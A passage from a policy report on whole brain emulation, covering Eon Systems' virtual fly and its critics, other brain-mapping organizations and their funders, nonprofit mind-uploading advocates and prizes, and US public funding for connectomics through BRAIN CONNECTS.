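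An experiment soon strengthened this objection. About two and a half weeks after the video, Bingni Brunton's group at the University of Washington posted a preprint on what they called a digital sphinx. They turned the connectome of the worm C. elegans into a network, fed it signals from a virtual fly's senses and trained a small additional network to translate its output into leg movements. The worm has no legs and only 302 neurons, fewer than the motor neurons that control a fly's legs. Троицкий вариант reports that the sphinx walked with realistic joint movements and coordination. The cases differ in that Brunton's group trained their interface, while Eon chose much of its own by hand. But the sphinx shows that lifelike walking is almost no evidence that the brain model is right.

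The accuracy figures that circulated with the video do not resolve the critics' objections either. Wissner-Gross's announcement, which Human Progress reposted, said that Shiu's model had predicted motor behavior with 95 percent accuracy, and Andregg cited "91% behavior accuracy". The Verge's reporter, who had studied animal behavior for a master's degree, could not work out what the 91 percent figure meant. Троицкий вариант traces it to Shiu's 2024 paper, in which experiments confirmed 91 percent of 164 testable predictions, or 84 percent when the tests that switched neurons on with light are excluded. The predictions concerned feeding and antenna grooming, and none concerned the embodied fly. The 95 percent figure does not appear in the paper.

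Andregg has defended the word "upload", telling The Verge that he does not think of uploading "as a binary concept" and that it has different levels. He insisted that "this is, in our view, a real uploaded animal." The essay argues in reply that if a model with some measured wiring counts as a partial upload, Shiu's model was one in 2024, before anyone gave it a body. Untapped Ventures credits Shiu with the first fruit fly brain upload, apparently for that earlier work.

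Andregg has a point that emulation comes in degrees, since any emulation reproduces a brain at some chosen level of detail. But the levels are useful only if someone defines them before claiming an emulation, and Eon had not done so. The company says it is now drafting a framework for the fidelity of emulations and uploads and will ask outsiders to comment on it. If other groups adopted the framework, Eon, which expects to announce the first mouse emulation, would have written much of the standard used to judge its own work.

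Outsiders also have limited means to check the work. In March, The Decoder noted that Eon had released code for the brain model, which was already public, but not for its own connection between the model and the body. By mid-October, no peer-reviewed paper on that connection had appeared. Futurism repeated the company's account without questioning it, including Wissner-Gross's remark that "the question for the mouse becomes one of scale, not of kind". An official who read only such reports would have badly overestimated how close Eon was to emulating a mouse.

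### A stricter test of the same idea

In October 2026 a team at the University of California, Santa Cruz, ran a control that the Eon video had lacked. Their paper, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, used the NeuroMechFly body, the neuron settings from Shiu's model and a newer map of 172,433 neurons. This map included the nerve cord, so activity could travel from a sensory neuron to the motor neurons of the legs. The team did not train the network. One fixed rule converted smells and approaching objects into the firing of sensory neurons, and another converted the network's output into movement. For comparison, the team scrambled the wiring but kept each neuron's number of connections and whether those connections excite or inhibit.

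Twenty simulated flies then searched nine walled arenas for 32 sources of odor. They found 95 percent of the sources with the real wiring and 18 percent with the scrambled wiring. A random walk at the same speed found about 7 percent. The researchers also replayed the leg commands of successful flies from a rotated starting position with the senses disconnected, and these flies found 2 percent. The real wiring therefore contributes something that a random network of the same size does not, which Eon's video could not show.

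The network contributes less than the 95 percent suggests, however. One of the hand-written rules compares the odor on the left and right to work out which way to turn, then multiplies the result by a single number. The network supplies that number through the output of the mushroom body, the region where flies learn about smells, and a positive value makes the fly approach. In an arena with three odor sources, flies found none after the researchers removed their mushroom body, but the same flies found all three when the researchers fixed the number at a positive value. A constant could thus do the brain's part of the task, and the basic gait still comes from the body model.

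The tests without a body are more informative, because no controller can compensate for the network's errors. The researchers wrote down in advance how 15 known pathways should behave. Seven passed, in that they matched the animal and stopped working when the wiring was scrambled. In one of these, sugar makes the fly extend its mouthparts and a bitter taste suppresses the response. The escape jump failed because the neuron that triggers it drives its partner partly through electrical junctions, which do not appear in the map. When the team added the missing connection by hand, the signal got through.

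Smell and learning were less lifelike. About two thirds of the cells that encode odors fired regardless of the odor, compared with 5 to 10 percent in a living fly. The simulated flies learned to avoid an odor paired with a punishment signal, but they learned almost as well when the signal came without the odor. They learned the specific association only after the researchers reduced one class of synapse to 15 percent of its original strength.

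This work came from a public university, seven months after Eon's video. A private group that is first with a virtual fly therefore gains only a short lead, because the fly's maps, neuron settings and body model are all available to others.

### E11 Bio and protein barcodes

E11 Bio aims to build tools for mapping whole brains, starting with the mouse, and to make a mouse map affordable. Todd Huffman and Andrew Payne founded it in 2021 as one of the first focused research organizations. Its method is meant to reduce the labor of proofreading.

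In an electron microscope image, every neuron is the same shade of gray. When a thin branch disappears at a damaged section or squeezes between its neighbors, the tracing software can use only the branch's shape and direction, and may continue along the wrong cell. E11 gives each neuron protein tags that work as a barcode. Ten proteins that a neuron can either have or lack allow 1,024 combinations. Researchers expand the tissue and read the proteins as colors under a fluorescence microscope. If the same code appears on both sides of a gap, the software can join the pieces, and if the code changes partway along a branch, the software has probably merged two cells.

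Neurons must make these protein barcodes while they are alive, so the method suits laboratory animals but can't be used on a human brain that Nectome or a brain bank has already fixed. E11 could therefore help produce the first mouse connectome, while a human connectome might still require other methods.

E11 began to publish its datasets and release its software in 2025, in line with its mission to help other laboratories, companies and investors. Neurotech Futures does not list E11's donors or budget. It reports that Convergent Research, a nonprofit that launches organizations like E11, has put $400 million into about a dozen of them, an average of roughly $33 million each. Eon also plans to map the mouse brain with expansion microscopy, so it could use E11's tools without paying to develop them.

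### Allen, Janelia, Google and Astera

The Allen Institute in Seattle helped map a cubic millimeter of mouse cortex. Its newest large project, the Brain Health accelerator, launched in June 2026 and will look for the cells and circuits that fail in Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, Huntington's and ALS. The Bezos family made a personal gift, whose size the announcement does not give, and Amazon Web Services will provide cloud storage and computing. The institute promises "a radically open science approach" (Allen Institute, 2026). The project will use human tissue from the start, which could make it relevant to human emulation, but it does not plan to map a whole brain.

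Janelia, which the Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds, is ending its rodent work and closing two other programs. It will build an AI tool to analyze brain recordings from its new transparent fish. McMurray reports in *Janelia Research Campus phases out rodent work* that some of the scientists who must close their laboratories feel betrayed, despite Janelia's offer of support. The effect on brain emulation is mixed, because the fish is a good animal for learning how structure determines function, but one of the best-equipped private mapping centers will not be mapping the mouse.

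Some of the people who built the fly maps are also turning away from larger brains. Bock, now at the University of Vermont, has a $19 million project to make electron microscopy available to researchers who lack the equipment. He plans many small comparative studies rather than another connectome on the scale of the fly's.

Janelia, Google Research, the Medical Research Council's laboratory, the University of Cambridge and the Champalimaud Foundation in Lisbon jointly led the male fly project. Its listed funders include the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, the Wellcome Trust, the Medical Research Council and a German foundation, Boehringer Ingelheim Fonds. Google is not among them, so it probably contributed staff, software and computing rather than grants.

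The project's leaders want to know how genes shape wiring and behavior. They found that about 95 percent of the cells in the fly's brain are common to both sexes. The other 5 percent may underlie behaviors such as courtship and egg laying. Greg Jefferis, a senior author in Cambridge, hopes the work will eventually help explain autism and schizophrenia, which have a strong genetic basis. He and his colleagues expect their methods to be useful for larger brains, but they do not present emulation as a goal.

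The Astera Institute, a nonprofit, has committed the largest sum, more than $1 billion over ten years for research, fellowships and investments. Neurotech Futures lists it among the organizations that combine neuroscience and AI, but does not break the sum down or describe any terms for sharing data. Counting the $1 billion as money for brain emulation would be a mistake.

### Stanford's digital brain

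In November 2026 Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute launched the Stanford Digital Brain Project, which aims to build a digital twin of the human brain. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife, Mary, support the project, with additional money from the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai. Stanford declined to tell The Transmitter how much they are giving. The team wants to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people and train an AI model on it, although the project's name could easily suggest an emulation. Chan (2026) reported in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* that the researchers were still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants.

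The project combines two kinds of scan taken from outside the head and will not map individual neurons. Magnetic resonance imaging locates activity to within about a millimeter by tracking blood flow, which responds slowly. Magnetoencephalography, which picks up the faint magnetic fields of active neurons through a wearable helmet, times activity to the millisecond but locates it poorly. A cubic millimeter of human cortex can hold about 16,000 neurons, so even magnetic resonance imaging measures the combined activity of thousands of cells.

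The researchers propose that a model forced to match both kinds of scan and people's behavior will predict brain activity in finer detail than either scanner can record. They expect its predictions to rival recordings from electrodes inside the brain, and plan to test the model on data it has not seen and compare it with simpler models. Nobody has yet shown that this works, and if it does, the result would be a simulation rather than an emulation.

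According to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), the model should help scientists understand the brain and, later, guide treatment. Daniel Yamins, one of the researchers, gives the example of working out where to intervene to move a brain from a diseased state to a healthy one. A good simulation would be enough for that. One advantage over a connectome is that researchers could build the simulation with data from living volunteers and compare it with them again later.

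### What the money is for

| Organization or project | Who pays | Sum | Stated aim | What it shares | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eon Systems | Protocol Labs and other investors | $3.5 million seed round | emulate a mouse, then a human | code for the brain model; not its link to the body as of March 2026 | Untapped Ventures; The Decoder |
| E11 Bio | donors not named | no figure given; such groups typically start with $50 million to $100 million | cheaper tools for mapping the mouse brain | datasets and software | Neurotech Futures |
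| Allen Institute, Brain Health accelerator | Bezos family, with Amazon Web Services as partner | no figure given | treatments for brain diseases | data, tools and findings | Allen Institute |
| Male fly connectome | Howard Hughes Medical Institute, Wellcome Trust, Medical Research Council and others | no figure given | how genes and wiring shape behavior | the full map, for any use with credit | Wired-GOV; *The cyborg fly* |
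| Stanford Digital Brain Project | Mark and Mary Stevens, Clara Wu Tsai | undisclosed | brain research and clinical care | data and models, free to researchers, some under controlled access | The Transmitter; Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute |

Only Eon's backers are funding emulation itself, and theirs is the only small sum in the table. The other funders can reach their goals without running a model of a whole brain. A donor who wants a treatment for Parkinson's disease has no reason to pay for the last and most speculative steps of emulation, and might well object if a grantee proposed to run a copy of a human brain. Donors could therefore fund the field as far as a mouse connectome and no further.

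The donors do not control how the maps are used after publication, because they favor open release. The license on the male fly connectome lets anyone, including a company or a foreign government, reuse the data if they give credit. In November 2026 a researcher with no specific funding for the work used that map and the newer female map to study how a virtual fly copes when artificial actuators replace its own. The resulting single-author paper, *The cyborg fly* (2026), thanks the two mapping teams and the developers of the virtual bodies for releasing their work, and a Dutch university for time on its computing cluster.

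## Nonprofit advocates of mind uploading

Several nonprofit organizations want a running emulation of a human being, which most donors to brain mapping do not ask for. They often call it mind uploading, because they hope that a particular person could go on living as the emulation. They offer prizes and grants of $1,000 to $100,000, which would pay for very little of the work. They use this money, along with roadmaps, workshops and argument, to interest other people in doing the work.

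### What the advocates want

Many advocates hope to survive their own deaths. In *Rules for the Brain Preservation Technology Prize* (2010), the Brain Preservation Foundation described the procedure it wanted to reward as "a validated, scientifically sound alternative to death". It expected preserved people to wait for decades until someone could repair or emulate their brains. The Carboncopies Foundation has a similar hope. Its legal name ends in "for Substrate Independent Minds", meaning minds that could run on something other than a brain. Its profile on the charity listing Idealist, *Carboncopies Foundation for Substrate Independent Minds INC*, calls emulation "the most promising technological path to overcoming our fundamental limitations".

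Others give a scientific reason. In *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), the Carboncopies Foundation argues that neuroscientists collect correlations but struggle to combine them into an explanation of a whole brain. Emulation requires "models that work", so a model that fails exposes a gap in the theory behind it. The foundation also expects doctors to test treatments on a model of a patient's brain before treating the patient. Mainstream laboratories and health agencies already share these aims, so this is the easiest case to make to a government.

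The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that has promoted ambitious technologies since the 1980s, is mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Such a system might pursue harmful goals. The institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) proposes emulation as a source of software minds that would be "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". If these minds arrived before AGI, they might make it less dangerous. The institute says the plan works only if AGI is not very close, a concerted effort can greatly speed up emulation, and the hurry creates no new dangers. It also reports a worry, on which experts had not agreed, that the neuroscience behind emulation would help people build AGI sooner without making it safer.

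Given Schons's optimistic date of the late 2040s, the first condition holds only if AGI is more than twenty years away. The word "simply" is also doubtful, because the first human emulations would probably not copy any one person, and nobody can say whose values such a mind would have. Salamon made a more modest claim in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. She argued that emulation is "not a stable resting point" but may help people build safe AI.

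### The Brain Preservation Prize

Ken Hayworth co-founded the Brain Preservation Foundation in 2009. In its case for a prize, the Brain Preservation Foundation (2015) claimed that researchers could probably preserve a whole brain within five years if they had the resources. It blamed their inaction on a "social impasse" and thought that defining success precisely could break it. The entrepreneur Saar Wilf pledged $100,000 for the prize in 2010, and the purse eventually reached $106,940.

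The foundation offered a quarter of the purse for preserving a mouse brain, or one of similar size, in a laboratory. The rest would go to the first team to preserve a large brain, such as a pig's, with a method suitable for a hospital patient and potentially available for less than $20,000. For either prize, every neuron and synapse had to remain traceable under an electron microscope, and the team had to make a convincing case that the brain would last more than 100 years in storage. Each team also had to succeed with two brains, the second in front of a foundation representative, and publish its method in a peer-reviewed journal.

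Judges could not image a whole brain at that resolution, so the foundation devised a sampling test. The judges would cut the brain at one-millimeter intervals and inspect each exposed face, 30 to 50 of them for a pig. They would also image at least three small blocks in three dimensions and check that they could follow every connection through each block. In its rules, the foundation calls this combination "irrefutable proof" that a method preserves the wiring of the entire brain, which is too strong. Each block needed to be only ten micrometers on a side, so three of them could total as little as three millionths of a cubic millimeter. The test can show that a brain is intact throughout and that its connections are traceable in a few places, so it is reasonable to infer that they are traceable elsewhere.

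Two teams submitted brains in September 2015. Shawn Mikula, of a Max Planck institute in Germany, had embedded a mouse brain in plastic, and Aurelia Song had used her own method on a rabbit brain. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Newly invented Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation procedure wins Brain Preservation Prize* recounts that Hayworth found damage in the core of the mouse brain and disqualified it. He then spent four months on the rabbit brain, imaging hundreds of regions and examining three in three dimensions. Song's team won $26,735 in February 2016 and the remaining $80,000 in 2018 for a pig brain. The foundation had expected to award both prizes within five years of offering them, but it took more than seven.

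Hayworth and the Princeton neuroscientist Sebastian Seung examined the rabbit brain as the two official judges, according to Prisco's *The Small Mammal Brain Preservation Prize Has Been Won* (2016). The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Prize Overview* bars the foundation's officers and judges from competing. Hayworth was still judging a technology that he had founded an organization to promote, but his decisions suggest he was strict. He rejected Mikula's brain although it came very close, and years later he did not accept that Nectome's best human tissue was traceable.

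The prize achieved its sponsors' aim in the laboratory but has had less effect in medicine. The foundation wanted hospitals to offer an affordable procedure to anyone who asked, and planned another prize for the first surgical team to perform it legally in a particular country. Instead, Song left to start Nectome, whose price is more than twelve times the prize's target. In *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain*, the Brain Preservation Foundation announced the 2018 award but said it did not yet support offering the method to patients, because one laboratory success could not establish quality control. An opinion piece on its site, *The prize win is a vindication of the idea of cryonics*, proposed clinical trials in which doctors would examine brain samples from every patient and publish the results. Nectome has announced no such trial, and the foundation has no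 power to require one.

### Workshops and tests

Foresight's 2023 workshop brought thirty researchers to Oxfordshire for two days. They formed groups, wrote proposals and voted on them, and the top three received $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. The $3,000 grant went toward a survey of ways to image neurons and synapses. The $2,000 grant paid for a plan to emulate the simplest suitable set of neurons and check that a memory had survived. Speakers often described goals far more ambitious than these grants could fund. Song suggested that someone could upload a human brain within five years, and that scanning every synapse would take a year and cost less than $100 million. The 2025 survey by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues puts the cost of the first mouse connectome at about $100 million or more.

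The workshops have probably mattered more for bringing people together. *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) lists more than sixty participants, including Song, the two founders of E11 Bio, Philip Shiu of Eon Systems and Michael Andregg, who then worked at another company and now runs Eon. Protocol Labs helped pay for junior researchers to attend, and its founder, Juan Benet, gave a talk there. Protocol Labs later led Eon's seed round, though nothing shows that the workshop caused the investment.

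The Carboncopies Foundation works mainly through volunteers. Its *Transparency and Trust* reports more than 25 workshops, 10 publications and 150 volunteers, and promises "rigorous financial oversight", but gives no figures for income or spending. The foundation maintains a roadmap and is writing an ethics framework that covers patients' consent and fair access. Its largest project is the Brain Emulation Challenge. The foundation's software lead rebuilt the challenge's main software engine for his undergraduate thesis.

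The challenge is meant to test methods for turning brain data into a model. Nobody knows the correct model of a real brain in advance, so the foundation's software grows artificial neurons, connects them and trains the circuit to perform a hidden function. It then simulates the data that a microscope or electrode would collect from the circuit, including noise and errors. Contestants receive only these data and try to rebuild the circuit, and the organizers score the result against the original. A method that fails on this easier problem is unlikely to work on a mouse, but one that succeeds could still fail on living tissue, which contains things the artificial brain leaves out.

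Carboncopies says data collection is no longer the only bottleneck and that the field's main difficulty is now building and validating models. Zanichelli and colleagues say the main difficulty is a shortage of good experimental data. Each view favors the work its proponents do or want funded, but the two are partly compatible, since a test on artificial brains could show which data are worth collecting. An independent test would also help governments, which might otherwise have to judge a mouse emulation from Eon by Eon's own framework. As of December 2025, the challenge had not yet opened.

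Carboncopies and the Brain Preservation Foundation also run a contest on whether anyone can read a memory from a dead brain, a question that preservation companies leave to the future. They offer $100,000 for the first decoding of a "non-trivial" memory from a static map of synapses. In November 2025 they gave $25,000 to each of four papers that had made progress toward this goal. The event drew more neuroscientists than its 115-person room could hold, which suggests interest well outside the uploading movement. The panel had not yet settled what "non-trivial" means.

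### Promises with dates

The Russian entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov founded the 2045 Initiative in February 2011 to make people immortal by 2045, according to ABC News' *Human Immortality in 33 Years Claims Dmitry Itskov's 2045 Initiative* (2012). TweakTown listed its first goals as remotely controlled human-like robots by 2020 and a human brain in a robotic body by 2025. Computer models of the brain and, finally, holographic bodies would follow.

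In 2012 Itskov wrote to the 1,266 people on the Forbes list of billionaires to ask for money, and Popular Science's *Billionaires* (2012) printed part of the letter. Digital Trends reported that none of the billionaires publicly contributed. The next year he planned a company through which investors could fund the research and get first access to the results, according to Fortune's *How would you like to invest in immortality* (2013). He told the BBC in 2016 that he was "100 percent confident" of success within thirty years.

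Both early deadlines have passed. Engineers had built remotely controlled humanoid robots by 2020, so that goal was within reach without Itskov's help. Nobody has moved a human brain into a robot. By Schons's estimates, 2045 would be slightly early for a human emulation even if everything went well.

### The 2025 report and its list of projects

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* makes a more careful appeal to funders. Niccolò Zanichelli, Maximilian Schons, Isaak Freeman, Philip Shiu and Anton Arkhipov wrote it, and the Fieldcrest Foundation paid for it. Zanichelli had attended both Foresight workshops, and the acknowledgements thank Hayworth, Andregg and Andrew Payne, a co-founder of E11. The report recommends focused research organizations and specialized start-ups for large projects, so its advice would benefit some of the people who helped produce it. The advice may still be right,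 and the White House has made a similar case.

Zanichelli and colleagues give basic science, faster clinical testing and safer AI as reasons to pursue emulation. They explicitly leave out consciousness and the preservation of personality, the central concerns of people who hope to be uploaded. Leaving these out makes the report much easier for a public agency to use. Their short summary of the report lists projects a funder could support at each level of spending.

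| Budget from about | Scientific work | Money and institutions |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | catalogs of public data; tests for emulation models | workshops, roadmaps, small prizes |
| $1 million | missing recordings from worm, fly and zebrafish; better proofreading software | lobbying governments for science funding; seed money for companies and nonprofits |
| $10 million | a map of 10 mm³ of mouse brain; recordings and scans of 5 to 20 insects | new focused research organizations; a large public contest |
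| $100 million | emulation of an insect; first mouse connectome | a venture fund; an endowment; a program modeled on DARPA, the US military's research agency |
| $1 billion | emulation of a mouse; partial human connectomes | a second BRAIN Initiative, or large groups of donors |
| $10 billion | emulation of a human, in about a decade or more | a coalition of governments, philanthropy and industry |

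The coalition is modeled on the Human Genome Project or CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that many governments fund jointly. The advocacy groups work almost entirely in the first row. Governments appear in the second row as targets of lobbying and in the last as partners. Private donors could pay for the insect projects, and Zanichelli and colleagues hope that validated emulations of small animals will justify the large investments that mammals require. On this plan, private groups would emulate flies or fish first, which would help persuade governments to pay for the rest.

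### To be first, or to bring governments in

Of these advocates, only Itskov offered his backers priority access to uploading. The Brain Preservation Foundation wanted hospitals to adopt brain preservation, and Foresight cares more about whether emulation arrives before AGI than about who builds it. Carboncopies' mission includes conducting research, but its main projects are tests and plans for others to use. People who hope to be uploaded have little reason to care whether a company or a government ministry does it, as long as it happens in time and they can afford it.

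So far, though, these advocates have mostly influenced private groups. Nectome grew out of the prize, and Eon's leaders and main investor were regulars in the same small circle. Carboncopies lists Eon and Memazing, Seung's new venture, as signs of progress. The case for the American mouse-mapping program, by contrast, makes no appeal to uploading.

If the advocates did win over governments, a private head start in mapping would probably end soon afterward, because public programs can pay for microscopes and proofreaders on a scale that no start-up has matched, and they usually publish the results. A head start in modeling might last longer. A company that joined the coalition with a working mouse emulation could use the shared maps and keep its own methods private, much as Eon withheld the code that links its fly model to a body. That would depend on the terms of membership, which Zanichelli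 and colleagues do not discuss.

Foresight argues for emulation on the grounds that the order in which technologies arrive could determine how safe the future is. A government might also accept this argument but reject the coalition, preferring a national program under its own control to a shared laboratory.

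## The case against a private lead: public science and scientific doubt

A government that preferred a national program could build on a lot of existing public work. Public agencies have paid for much of the mapping that companies such as Eon depend on, and publicly funded institutions have run the largest brain simulations. One argument against a private lead is therefore that governments are already ahead. Many neuroscientists would say that neither governments nor companies lead, because nobody yet knows what an emulation requires. An official who thinks governments are ahead would want to protect the public programs, while one who thinks nobody is close would see little worth protecting or seizing.

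### Who paid for the maps

The fly connectome in Eon's demonstration was started with private money but finished largely with public money. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute paid for the images, and the FlyWire consortium traced them into the map described in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024). In *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception* (2025), NIH calls FlyWire a project of its BRAIN Initiative, a neurotechnology program it has run for more than a decade. Eon also took its brain model and virtual body from public universities.

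The map of a cubic millimeter of mouse cortex began with the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. In the mid-2010s, IARPA asked whether scientists could "reverse-engineer" the brain to improve artificial intelligence. Its program, Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS), paid for the first stage, and the NIH BRAIN Initiative later added money and technical advice. The Allen Institute, a private nonprofit, led the work with Baylor College of Medicine and Princeton University. More than 150 scientists worked on the map for over seven years. Teams once worked 12-hour shifts for 12 straight days to cut and image the tissue, and the data came to 1.6 petabytes. Scientists with BRAIN Initiative funding also started a company to help analyze the results, so in this case the public program came before the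 private company.

BRAIN CONNECTS, the program that grew out of MICrONS, is the largest public commitment to mapping a mammal's brain. According to NIH, its first round is 11 grants worth a projected $150 million over five years, about 43 times Eon's seed round. Five projects develop electron microscopy for the mouse brain. Three use genetic barcodes, which a sequencing machine can read, to trace neurons over long distances. The other three image human and other primate brains with powerful magnets and X-rays, at a resolution too coarse to show synapses.

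Harvard won one of the biggest awards, worth $30 million according to Harvard MCB's *Jeff Lichtman Awarded NIH BRAIN Initiative Grant to Map Entire Mouse Brain*. Despite the title, the team committed to mapping 10 cubic millimeters, about a fiftieth of the brain, to test whether the method could scale, according to the project summary in HigherGov's *A Center for High-Throughput Integrative Mouse Connectomics*. The Allen Institute is developing a rival pipeline for the whole mouse brain. AI Analytics' *Center for a pipeline of high throughput integrated volumetric electron microscopy* lists $5.6 million for it in 2024 alone and an end date of August 2028. Without this money, two of the strongest mapping groups in the world would be much smaller.

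NIH also has more say over the Harvard project than it would under an ordinary grant, because the project is a cooperative agreement in which agency staff take a larger part. The Allen Institute and Google also work in this program, so a good part of the private expertise in mapping mouse brains already serves a public plan.

### Human-scale simulations

Public institutions have also run the largest models. A team under Markus Diesmann at Germany's Jülich Research Centre plans to simulate a network on the scale of the human brain on JUPITER, then the world's fourth most powerful supercomputer. Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* reports that the team has shown the machine can run a network with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, as many as the human cerebral cortex has. The team now intends to combine existing models of smaller regions.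 Diesmann argues that large networks can do things that small ones cannot, so researchers need to run them at full size to discover what those things are.

The 2024 simulation at Fudan, a Chinese state university, had about four times as many neurons as Jülich's network but averaged 600 connections per neuron, compared with about 5,000 in Jülich's. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours.

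Both teams estimated the wiring, so their models are simulations. Zanichelli and colleagues treat runs of this size as feasibility tests. The tests matter to a government because they show that the hardware for a very large model exists and that its own scientists can program it. But they give a state only a temporary advantage over companies, since the largest AI developers now own far more processors than Fudan used.

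China's national brain program began in 2021 with about 5 billion yuan (roughly $700 million) for its first five years. It supports basic research on how the brain produces cognition, work on brain disease, and computing inspired by the brain. Its published aims do not include emulation. Brain-inspired computing comes closest, but engineers can borrow a principle from the brain without copying any particular brain. IARPA also wanted principles of this kind from MICrONS.

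### What would make one of these a state program

None of these efforts has emulation as its stated goal. NIH justifies BRAIN CONNECTS by what wiring diagrams could reveal about brain function and disease, and its teams will succeed if they deliver maps and affordable methods. To turn such an effort into a state program for emulation, officials would have to ask for a running model, built from one animal's wiring and activity, that predicts how the animal responds in situations the modelers have not seen. They would also need someone with the authority to make the mapping, recording and modeling teams work on the same animal. NIH now divides these tasks among separate grants, and the teams choose most of their own questions.

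MICrONS came closest to becoming a public emulation program. Its scientists recorded about 76,000 neurons in a living mouse, mapped the same tissue and trained models to predict how the cortex responds to video. If IARPA had then required a model that ran on the measured wiring, it would have had an emulation program for a cubic millimeter of cortex. IARPA would not have needed a new law to do this and, as an intelligence agency, might not have announced it.

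The US government could easily find a reason to fund a public emulation program. The House Appropriations Committee already describes American biomedical research spending as "countering China's growing threat in basic science research". A budget official could extend that argument to emulation, although nobody on the committee appears to have done so.

### How secure is the public money?

In the spring of 2025 the Trump administration cancelled two BRAIN CONNECTS grants as part of wider cuts to Harvard's federal funding over the university's handling of antisemitism. The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts* reported that the grants had provided $3.3 million and $1.1 million the year before. The teams, which included scientists at Princeton, Cambridge, the Allen Institute and Google, were building microscopes to map the mouse hippocampal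 formation, which is important for memory. Ila Fiete of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one of the investigators, called the decision "a big blow for the field". Harvard offered to cover up to 80 percent of lost grant money until June 2026, so private money would have supported part of the public program for a time.

The cancelled connectome grants have probably been restored. On September 3, 2025, a federal judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Harvard, and agencies began to reinstate awards within days, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Research Funding Will Resume, Government Signals*. The next month, Niederhelman and Rai (2025) reported in *A Majority of Frozen Federal Funding Has Been Restored, Harvard Says* that Harvard had received payments on most of the funding it had lost. HigherGov's entry for the larger connectome grant, last modified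 two days after the ruling, lists it as ongoing until August 2028, with $21.5 million committed so far. ScienceDex's *Jeff W Lichtman*, a profile compiled from NIH records, shows 2025 awards of $3.7 million and $1.1 million for two BRAIN CONNECTS projects.

The government has appealed, and on October 5, 2026, its lawyers told an appeals court in Boston that the lower court had no authority to restore the grants and that the dispute belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles contract cases. The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) described the judges as skeptical and put the money at stake at nearly $2.7 billion. Even if Harvard wins, its partners have learned that a political dispute with one university can stop work at several others, which is a serious weakness in a program that depends on engineers staying together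 for years.

The BRAIN Initiative's budget has been a larger problem than the Harvard case. Part of the money comes from NIH's ordinary appropriations, and the rest from the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that set a different amount for each year through 2026.

| Fiscal year | Ordinary funding ($ million) | Cures Act ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 |
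| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |

The figures up to 2025 come from the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*, and those for 2026 from The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in ‘bad’ NIH funding bill* (2026). They suggest that funding fell mainly because scheduled Cures Act payments declined, rather than because Congress turned against neuroscience. When the Cures Act payment tripled in 2023, Congress halved the ordinary funding, and it did not restore that money when the payments fell.

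The Cures Act funding schedule has now run out. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reported that 150 organizations had asked for $468 million in ordinary funding for 2027. If Congress keeps ordinary funding at the 2026 level of $234 million, the initiative's total budget will fall by 45 percent, to about a third of its peak. The House bill contains no Cures Act money, according to a summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *House puts $48.8 billion toward biomedical research, cuts CDC by $1 billion*, calculated that the bill would raise the whole NIH budget by 0.2 percent. That is less than $100 million, or about half of what the BRAIN Initiative is losing. The president had asked for a cut of $5.2 billion, but the House committee refused.

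The totals also don't show that NIH now funds more grants for several years up front, so each uses up more of a single year's budget. This contributed to a 37 percent fall in the number of new neuroscience grants in 2025. IOCDF's *FY26 BRAIN Sign On Letter* (2025), an appeal to Congress from a charity for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, said the BRAIN Initiative had funded half of all proposals in 2024 and expected fewer than 20 percent to succeed in 2025. IOCDF was asking for money, so it had reason to choose the bleakest forecast. NIH also has fewer staff, and in January 2026 acting directors were running 13 of its 27 institutes and centers.

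Mapping has fared better than the rest of the BRAIN Initiative. NIH lists BRAIN CONNECTS among the projects it most wants to sustain, and the first round of grants, at about $30 million a year, takes less than a tenth of even the 2025 budget. NJIT's *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)* shows that NIH has reopened part of the program to applicants, with deadlines in July 2026 and February 2027, and still expects it to last ten years. By contrast, a new program for teams that study brain circuits offers about $1 million a year, and The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026) reported that applicants had 38 days to respond. The cuts therefore probably fall hardest on the smaller laboratories that record from living neurons, and emulation lacks these recordings more than it lacks maps.

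If public funding shrank, private groups might well lead a field that was moving more slowly, because they use what the public programs produce. NIMH's *Data Archives for the BRAIN Initiative* describes eight public archives that hold nearly 14 petabytes. A whole mouse brain imaged at 10-nanometer resolution would need about an exabyte, roughly 70 times as much. A company could afford to store a compressed copy, but no start-up has offered to maintain one for everyone else.

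### The argument that nobody is close

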